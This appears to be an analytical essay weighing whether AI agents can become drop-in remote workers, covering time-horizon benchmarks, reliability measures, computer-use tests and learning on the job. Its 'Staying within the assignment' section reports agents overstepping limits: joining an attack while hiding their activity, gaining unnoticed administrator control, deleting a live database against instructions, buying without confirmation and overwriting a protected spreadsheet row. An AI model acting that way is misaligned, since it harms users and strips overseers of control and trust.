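*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the faster growth since 2024 will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small share of the total, but it can't grow much faster than total spending for long. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, suggests that this slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

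AI may, however, be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on November 5 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that much of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of it. The horizons don't settle the argument, but their growth has not sped up further so far. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January.

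### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the main differences in a passage that Witkin quotes to criticize their work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

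The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. The horizon is therefore a fair way to compare an agent with a new hire, but Aschenbrenner expected the agent to keep pace with colleagues who had been on the job for months.

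If agents were worse at messy work but improved at the same rate, the forecast would come true later than the charts suggest. Kwa and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their original tasks, where agents did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, though the data for many of these fields were weaker than for software.

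METR expects agents' horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If horizons double every four months, a field where they are a tenth as long as in software is about 13 months behind, and a field where they are a hundredth as long is more than two years behind. Agents that could do month-long programming projects at the end of 2027 might finish only tasks of a day or two in some other remote jobs, which would refute the claim about "basically all cognitive jobs".

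The November update gives newer evidence about work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Both tasks test skills that an automated AI researcher would need, and a program can't check the answers to either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested two still newer models and four others on real work from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

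Naam argues that agents are also improving more slowly in practice than on the benchmark. He used figures released by OpenAI and Google on how often their staff's agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

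Part of that gap comes from comparing different things. A company's researchers know their own projects, so the tenfold difference between insiders and newcomers could explain much of the gap, leaving a factor of three or four. People may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, closing a fourfold gap would take two doublings, or about eight months, and the forecast has only thirteen months left.

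## How dependable are agents?

Claude Mythos Preview may fail at half of 16-hour tasks, and nothing marks the failures, so somebody has to check all its work. An agent that gets each part of a ten-part project right 95% of the time gets the whole project right only 60% of the time. METR uses the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate, but Marcus complains that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. An employer who wanted to hand over work without checking it might ask for 99% success. The best estimate is that Mythos Preview reaches that rate on tasks of a few minutes, and even that is an extrapolation.

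### A half-life for agents

A simple formula for converting one success rate into another comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon h:

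chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by running for longer.

The table applies the formula to a horizon of 16 hours. Its last column shows how long agents would take to reach the higher success rate on tasks they already complete 50% of the time, if horizons double every four months.

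| Success rate | Longest task | Delay after reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 3 years |

Ord thought the good fit to METR's data suggested why agents fail at long tasks. Such tasks may consist of many steps, where failing any one step can ruin the whole task, and agents may be bad at recovering from mistakes.

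But METR's measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is 3.1 hours, well short of the predicted 5.2. Naam's figure of 4 hours would still be too short. Other models also fall short of the formula's predictions. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula predicts a difference of about three times. Agents therefore fail more often on shorter tasks than a constant risk would imply, and their success rate falls more slowly on very long ones.

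Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, κ, to let the risk change:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is Ord's formula, and a lower κ makes the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a κ of about 0.69.

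With that value, its 99% horizon drops from 14 minutes to about 2 minutes. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the same two points, gives about 4 minutes. Hamilton found that both kinds of curve fit the data about equally well, although in his fits they differ far more at the extremes. Ord reports a twentyfold difference at 99% and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that determining which kind of curve is right for very rare failures would take well over 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228.

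### Does a good start predict a good finish?

Hamilton found the low values of κ encouraging. If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, an agent that gets through the first day without failing is less likely to fail on the second, and a manager could check its early work and then let it continue unsupervised.

A more mundane explanation, which Ord raised in a 2025 footnote, is that the risk of failure only seems to fall because the tasks on which agents last longest without failing are mostly the easy ones. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half suit it badly, with a half-life of 2 hours. The risk is constant within every task, but averaging the two groups gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.4 hours, a gap even wider than Mythos Preview's.

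Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't rule this out, however good the data are. Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. If every task has its own constant risk, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a task as on one run of a similar task twice as long. If the two chances are equal when the longer task is less than twice as long, the risk must be rising.

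Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling risk. For all five leading models in METR's older data, runs started at different times pointed to a rising risk. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When only tasks that people had actually been timed on were included, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise. The paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants carried out much of the mathematics, and its assumptions can't be verified from METR's data. The same rise would appear if tasks got harder for agents faster than they got longer for people. Still, the results offer little support for the idea that an agent that does well on its first day can be relied on for the second.

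### Right every time

An agent with an 80% success rate might always succeed at four-fifths of its tasks and always fail at the rest. Or it might have an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, in which case an employer would have to check all its work.

The tau-bench test, in which agents handle customer-service requests such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, introduced a measure of dependability called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent gets the same task right on all k attempts, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts succeeds. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%.

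OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). To answer the questions, a model must find and combine figures in real spreadsheets and reports, for example to work out California Medicaid's spending on medical transport.

Assuming the attempts are independent, Astra's average accuracy on a single attempt lies between 62.5% and 91%. It would be 62.5% if Astra always got some questions right and never got the others, and 91% (the fifth root of 0.625) if every question were equally hard for it. Astra might therefore be right nine times out of ten and still give at least one wrong answer in five attempts on more than a third of the questions. That would be good enough for a first draft of an analyst's monthly report, but not for the final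 version.

On METR's tasks, agents are more consistent from one attempt to the next than their average success rate alone would suggest, though their results still vary. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the outcomes were independent. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Ord's formula, with the same half-life for every task, would make it four times shorter.

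### Two years of small gains

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, including Arvind Narayanan, tested whether newer models are more dependable as well as more capable. They compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, after dropping the 24 airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors.

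Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the tools fail. It also asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

Overall reliability improved only a little in 24 months, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. They got better at estimating how often they succeed. On GAIA, however, they didn't get noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest models got worse.

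The overall score is a rough guide for an employer. Only a ninth of it measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. Another two ninths measure whether it takes the same steps and uses the same amount of computing, which an employer may not care about. Most models were already close to the maximum score for handling broken tools and changed formats, so they had little room to improve there.

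The low consistency of results is more worrying. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that gets a task right four times out of five scores only 0.36. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, though the team attributes this to larger models having more ways to approach a problem. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for GPT-6 Astra and its successors.

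### What checking costs

Companies already use tests, second signatures and review to get dependable results from undependable people, and they can do the same with agents. Ord notes that METR's human testers succeeded at only about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time, but somebody has to be able to recognise the good result. If the agent fails for the same reason every time, more attempts waste money.

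The value of reviewing an agent's work depends on how long the review takes. Suppose an employee checks everything an agent does and redoes whatever is wrong. For each task that would take the employee an hour, checking takes c hours and, if the agent's success rate is p, redoing takes another 1 − p hours on average. This saves time only if c is smaller than p. With an 80% success rate, the employee spends 18 minutes instead of an hour if checking takes a tenth as long as the work, but 72 minutes if checking takes as long as the work.

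Checking an agent's work can be quick when a computer does most of it, for instance by running a program's tests or confirming that accounts balance. Some checks are also quick for a person, and looking up a suspicious citation may take a lawyer only a minute. But finding out whether a legal memo has left out an important fact means reading the documents again. The answer to the Medicaid question is also slow to check, because most of the work is finding the right lines in the expenditure reports, and a careful reviewer has to find them too. The poor results on GAIA matter because an agent that could reliably flag its own doubtful answers would reduce the amount of checking people have to do.

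Long tasks make the problem worse if nobody checks the work until the end. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life with the cost of running agents. It finds that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while a person's cost rises in proportion to it. A task five half-lives long would take 32 attempts on average. This conclusion is too strong because the model assumes a constant risk of failure, an assumption Ord has since dropped. With the κ of 0.69 implied by Mythos Preview's horizons, the same task would take about 8 attempts.

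Splitting the task up helps even more. Under Ord's original formula, an agent that did the five parts one at a time, with a check after each, would need two attempts per part, or 10 short attempts instead of 32 long ones. But Aschenbrenner's remote worker was supposed to manage without a manager splitting up and checking its work. A second agent could do the checking, as in the critic loop that researchers have tried on freelance projects, though this helps less if both agents make the same mistakes.

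Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between agents that assist people and agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can benefit greatly from one that is right 90% of the time. If nobody reviews the work of an equally accurate customer-service agent, its mistakes in the other 10% of cases reach customers.

### Staying within the assignment

A remote worker also needs passwords and permissions, and an agent that misuses them can do serious damage even when its assigned task is small. Several agents misused their access in 2026, although the known cases happened during tests.

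In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents communicated with one another and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI then paused some model development for two weeks. Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

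During internal testing, an experimental version of GPT-6 Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff didn't notice immediately. GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Yeni Şafak adds that OpenAI strengthened its protections and used lessons from that attack to design tests of whether a model will do more than it is authorised to do.

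Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on September 29 that OpenAI had pulled the release of GPT-6.1. It did so because GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale seven weeks later.

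These cases don't show how often an agent in an accounts department would do something similar. Developers deliberately test models in situations that an office worker rarely meets, and a test of hacking skill encourages the model to hack. But smaller cases have also occurred in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

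In the team's customer-service tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The team left safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average score.

An employer can limit the damage an agent can do by giving it fewer permissions or requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. Banks and hospitals treat new employees much the same way. But an agent is slower to work with if it needs approval for steps an ordinary colleague takes alone, and someone has to decide in advance which steps need approval.

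### Misjudging what people want

An agent can also do the wrong job while staying within its permissions. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that a model can become very good at reaching a goal while acting against the person's intentions, according to The Straits Times.

Many early users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained about it, and a review in the newsletter thezvi, published in late November 2026, judged most of the feedback negative. The review found the model extremely intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted and prone to expanding the task. The company Every tried the model on its own coding, writing and design work, and said that nobody on its team who tried it went back to it. The model stopped too early when asked to build a complete program. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company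 had more to do to make its new models nice to work with.

Other users disagreed, especially those with hard, clearly defined problems. One said Astra had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5, and another praised it as a code reviewer. The research firm SemiAnalysis also found a large improvement in its behavior. On the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks.

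The reactions come from people who chose to post them, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that it matters less when another model supervises Astra and gives it narrow tasks, since several users who found Astra frustrating to deal with directly were happy to use it that way.

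## Can agents join a workplace like a new employee?

New employees also misjudge what people want, but less often after a few weeks of working with them. Aschenbrenner expected agents to make the same progress by reading the company's documents and messages. Agents in late 2026 can read those files and use a wide range of office software. There is much less evidence that they get better at a particular job by doing it, and much of that evidence comes from the companies that sell them. On computer tasks that take a person an hour or two, agents still lose track of instructions, miss messages from colleagues and hand in work they haven't checked.

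### Four ways to give an agent a company's knowledge

The simplest way to teach an agent about a company is to put the company's documents in the context window. The model can then read their exact wording and connect a clause in a contract with a remark in an email. But it keeps nothing when the session ends, and rereading a full window at every step is expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. At that price, a hundred steps with a million tokens in the window would cost $800 before any discount for repeated text.

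Retrieval is cheaper. A search program puts only the matching passages from the company's files in the context window, so the archive can be any size and a corrected document takes effect as soon as the program indexes it. Retrieval fails when the agent doesn't know what to look for. An agent preparing an invoice won't search for a special rule about one client if nothing on the invoice suggests the rule exists. Kwa and colleagues saw a related weakness in models up to early 2025. They told agents that a local file contained a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface, but the agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the guide only after an error.

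An agent can also keep written notes, or follow a file of standing instructions that its users maintain. The scaffold loads this text at the start of each session, so it carries over from one day to the next, and people can read and correct it. But it contains only what somebody thought worth writing down, and it goes out of date if nobody updates it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the company's own examples. It can teach a habit or style that nobody has put into words. But it needs plenty of examples, and a change of policy may require retraining. A model trained on confidential files might also reveal them to staff who aren't allowed to see them, whereas a search program can check each person's permissions first.

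A scaffold can combine these methods, but agents still lose information they have found, even within one session. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on long computer tasks, including an expenses claim that drew on receipts, bank records and an earlier report. Agents often kept what they had learned only in compressed reasoning, and had lost precise details by the time they filled in the claim. An agent that writes the amounts in a file as it finds them should avoid some of these errors, but it has to recognise which details will matter later.

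### Patel's argument about learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that none of this is enough. He had spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, which impressed him, but they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that models lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after training.

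He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played. No notes would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by playing, listening and adjusting.

Patel acknowledged that models learn within a session. When he rejected the first few paragraphs of a draft and showed the model his own versions, its later suggestions improved, but the next session started from nothing. He expected written summaries to preserve this learning poorly outside software engineering, and they sometimes failed even in software engineering. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that had taken a long time to find because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

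Patel's saxophone example favors his argument because nobody can put that skill into words, whereas much of what a new accountant has to learn is already in a manual or could be. His examples of transcripts and essays are harder for his opponents to explain, because that work is entirely text and his instructions still didn't work. Epoch AI also found that models pick up its house style poorly. How well Patel's argument applies to a job therefore depends on how much of the job people have never written down, which varies a lot between a claims department and a magazine.

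In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler answered that the limits Patel described exist only for people who don't make full use of the tools, and that 100 hours of tinkering wasn't much. This may be a good defence of the models, but it does little to defend Aschenbrenner's forecast, because an agent that takes more than 100 hours and unusual skill to get working properly isn't a drop-in worker.

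Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more careful reply below Patel's essay. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He thought models were measurably worse at this because they judged their own work poorly and learned less from each example. Both abilities were improving. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems if someone had offered it as an easy-to-use product, and that most useful tasks were held back by something other than a lack of learning on the job. Agents at the time couldn't match a programmer given three hours, and a better memory of the company would not have changed that.

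Greenblatt's last point was stronger in 2025 than it is now. As agents become able to do longer tasks, fewer of their failures come from a lack of general ability, and more should come from not knowing the particular workplace. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent able to do month-long tasks might learn the workplace as part of the task, since new employees start to finish their onboarding after about a month. But METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge, so a long time horizon on them doesn't show that an agent can learn a workplace.

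Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that he gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up the research needed. He imagined that a clumsy version would come first, with developers retraining a model on records of its work every week, and later every day. Both dates are later than Aschenbrenner's 2027 deadline.

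### Is pre-training for every job a substitute?

In December 2025, AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

The dilemma is less of a problem for the idea of an AI remote worker than for AGI. A developer has to teach a model Excel only once, and every customer then gets an agent that knows it. People also arrive at a new job already knowing Excel. But the developer can't teach the agent in advance what is known only inside each workplace, such as which supplier always sends the wrong invoice or which manager wants to hear bad news by telephone.

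Large contexts can replace some of that private knowledge. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The Decoder attributes the account to the payment company Stripe. If it is accurate, the agent navigated a huge, unfamiliar codebase without months of experience there. A migration is a favourable case, however, because the code contains most of what the agent needs to know and a program can check many of the changes.

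Patel also predicted that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought matching people might take another five to ten years. OpenAI says its 2026 product for companies learns from experience by building memories of past interactions. This fits the first half of his prediction quite well, but his estimate for matching people will take years to test.

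### What is context worth?

Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of knowing the workplace in a small comparison. They took real problems from one of METR's code repositories and timed the staff who maintained it. They gave some of the same problems to experienced contractors who had never seen the code. Maintainers scored the results as they would a colleague's work, giving 1 for work they could accept unchanged, 0.75 for work with only small blemishes and 0.25 for work that needed minor changes first.

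| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's mark | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that makes charts | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 76 minutes |
| Change a statistical resampling method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 93 minutes |
| Second half of a two-part problem | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 64 minutes |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 88 minutes |

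METR summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. But the last column shows that they took between about one hour and an hour and a half longer in every case, even though one problem took the maintainer four times as long as the others. That looks more like the time needed to find one's way around at the start than a permanent handicap, and a contractor who stayed for a second problem would presumably have been much quicker. With four problems, one of them done in a slightly different version, the pattern could easily be chance.

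If getting familiar with a project takes a mostly fixed amount of time, multiplying the estimate for a month-long project by ten to allow for unfamiliarity is too much. Bigger projects do require more knowledge, though, and Kwa and colleagues note that junior programmers often take weeks to become useful. A person learns a project once, while an agent without a good memory has to relearn it every session. An agent can reread code quickly, but it may be unable to rediscover something that isn't in the code.

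METR gave the same problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The contractors' times predicted the models' success fairly well, but the maintainers' times did not. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, which the models knew well, while the models had trouble with the wider context of a working codebase. These models are now two years old, and repeating the experiment with current ones would be one of the more useful tests of the onboarding claim.

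### From clicking to finishing

Aschenbrenner thought computer use would be the straightforward part. Anthropic was the first major developer to release a public version, in October 2024, which let Claude look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, based on a model called the Computer-Using Agent.

In mid-2025 Patel still considered such agents "pretty bad" and thought the technology was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2. He expected slow progress because an agent might have to run for two hours before its result could be checked during training, images take more computing to process than text, and there is no vast archive of recorded computer use to train on. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him they expected reliable computer use by the end of 2026. In their forecast, a user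 could tell an agent to do her taxes, and it would collect the receipts, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form.

The optimists were right about short tasks. The standard test is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on real operating systems. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task starts from a copy of a computer in a fixed state, with certain files and programs open. The agent gets an instruction and works through the screen, and a script then checks the state of the machine to determine whether the task succeeded. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of the test, according to Anthropic figures relayed by CodingFleet. GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.2%. Small details of the test software affect these results, and R&D World notes that Anthropic's figures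 followed a fix to its zoom tool and a higher limit on the model's output.

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. Tasks that short mostly test whether an agent can use a spreadsheet, not whether it can do the monthly accounts, so XLANG Lab and its collaborators built OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks that take a median of 1.6 hours. Most involve at least two programs or services. The team made its own copies of email, banking, chat and other websites so that it could control what they contained and check them afterwards. In some tasks a new message arrives while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for information it can't find anywhere else.

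These tasks are more realistic than earlier ones but still differ from a real job. About 90% came from a small group of trained annotators rather than people who do the work for a living, and the annotators learned many of the programs from tutorials and documentation. Each task also starts afresh, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent would be better at its thirtieth expenses claim than at its first.

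### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are on different scales

Each OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as the right amount in a field or the right document attached. If s is the share of a task's available points that an agent earns, there are two ways to average over N tasks:

partial credit = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that gets half the points on every task scores 50% on the first measure and zero on the second. The table shows the results XLANG Lab published in June 2026 for the three best models, each limited to 500 steps. The column on unfinished tasks is calculated from the two before it.

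| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Average score on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $26 |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, so the comparable figure is Opus 4.8's 54.8%. The improvement is about 18 points, which is large for three months but much smaller than a rise from 20.6% would be.

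Astra's partial score gives only a rough idea of how many tasks it finished. If it earned about as much partial credit on its unfinished tasks as the three models in the table did on theirs, it would have completed 52% to 56% of all tasks. If it averaged a much higher 65% on its unfinished tasks, it would have completed only 22%.

Later reports have made the confusion worse. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) gives scores of 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says an agent at 73% could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help. That would follow only if the score counted only fully completed tasks. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of tasks and scored 49.5% with partial credit, so its successor's 62.57% is almost certainly a partial-credit score, and Sai's 73% probably is too.

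Even scores of the same kind may come from different tests. *RSIAgent* (2026), which lets an agent explore new software by itself to improve, uses an August release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that work offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses the June release and all 108 tasks, but gives its agent a command line as well as the screen and has a different model play the simulated user. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 beats every other model at any given cost and passes Fable 5's best result for just over a third of the money, though this is the company's own comparison. Cost matters here because Opus 4.8, at $72 an attempt and a 20.6% completion rate, cost about $350 per finished task.

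Neither measure quite matches what an employer wants. Full completion counts a badly named file as a failure, while partial credit gives most of the marks to an expenses claim with the wrong total, which the finance department would send back. Full completion is the closer of the two for work that has to be right before anyone can use it.

### How agents fail at long computer tasks

Agents in the June tests could nearly always click the right button. They failed because they dropped a requirement from the instructions, relied on information that had since changed, or submitted their work without checking it. XLANG Lab found that the agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

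Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. On METR's tasks, the older Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% chance of completing work that takes a person about 12 hours. The strict scoring accounts for some of this gap, but the work is also different. According to Kwa and colleagues, none of the tasks in METR's original set needed a mouse.

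The agents failed some tasks that people find trivial. In one, a travel website shows an advertisement that drifts around the screen. The agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the advertisement has moved.

Agents often avoid the graphical interface when they can. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and direct changes to files. This is efficient, and an employer might well prefer it. But in a purchasing task, the model edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these methods and the graphical interface. It left the row intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. The two models bypassed the interface an ordinary user would see in about a third of the tasks that XLANG Lab examined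 for such behaviour. At a real company, that might also mean bypassing a deliberate control.

With 2026 almost over, the published scores don't support the forecast that Douglas and Bricken made. The expenses claim in OSWorld 2.0 is similar to the tax return they described, but smaller, and the June agents transferred much of the evidence to the form but got details wrong. Even if Astra finishes just over half of such tasks, few people would let it file their taxes unchecked. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small company's taxes by 2028. He also said he expected that agents in 2026 and 2027 would not manage a complicated week-long project on a computer, so he and Aschenbrenner can't both be right.

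### Working with colleagues

An employee also has to work out which co-workers have the information they need, ask them, and notice when an answer changes the plan. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a small simulated software firm. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes the firm as having its own servers for code, project management, shared files and chat, all preloaded with data. Language models play the other employees. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, human resources, finance and administration, and an agent may have to get a missing fact from a co-worker before it can continue. Agents can earn partial credit for unfinished work by reaching checkpoints.

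Xu and colleagues concluded that the agents of 2024 were not close to automating all of the firm's work, even though the tasks were well defined. Models have changed so much since then that the study's design now matters more than those results. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) notes that the firm's tasks give finance only cursory coverage. The simulated colleagues, which are language models following scripts, are also easier to deal with than real ones, who take holidays and may resent repeated questions.

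Newer evidence from OSWorld 2.0 suggests that agents communicate poorly even when they have the means to communicate well. In the purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading something else, and a later message changes the budget and the choice of supplier, but agents tended to continue with their original plan. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

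Only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and only six require it to ask the user something, so both samples are small. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned about 45% of the credit on the changing tasks, only slightly below their overall averages, so these changes may be one difficulty among many. On knowing when to ask, Opus 4.7 scored 52% and GPT-5.5 scored 43%, although their overall scores were almost the same. A company choosing an agent to work among its staff would therefore learn little about this skill from the overall score.

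### What the sellers of AI co-workers offer

OpenAI now sells a product it describes in nearly the same terms as Aschenbrenner's forecast. OpenAI (2026) announced Frontier, a platform for building and managing "AI coworkers", on February 5, 2026. The company started from how businesses bring in new employees, who get training, learn the company's language, receive feedback and are given access to the systems they need. HP, Oracle, State Farm and Uber were among the first customers.

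To onboard agents, Frontier connects a company's databases, customer records, support tickets and internal programs so that every agent can draw on the same information. This mainly gives agents better access to material for their context windows. It helps an agent find a customer's contract, for example, but it can't supply information that nobody has recorded.

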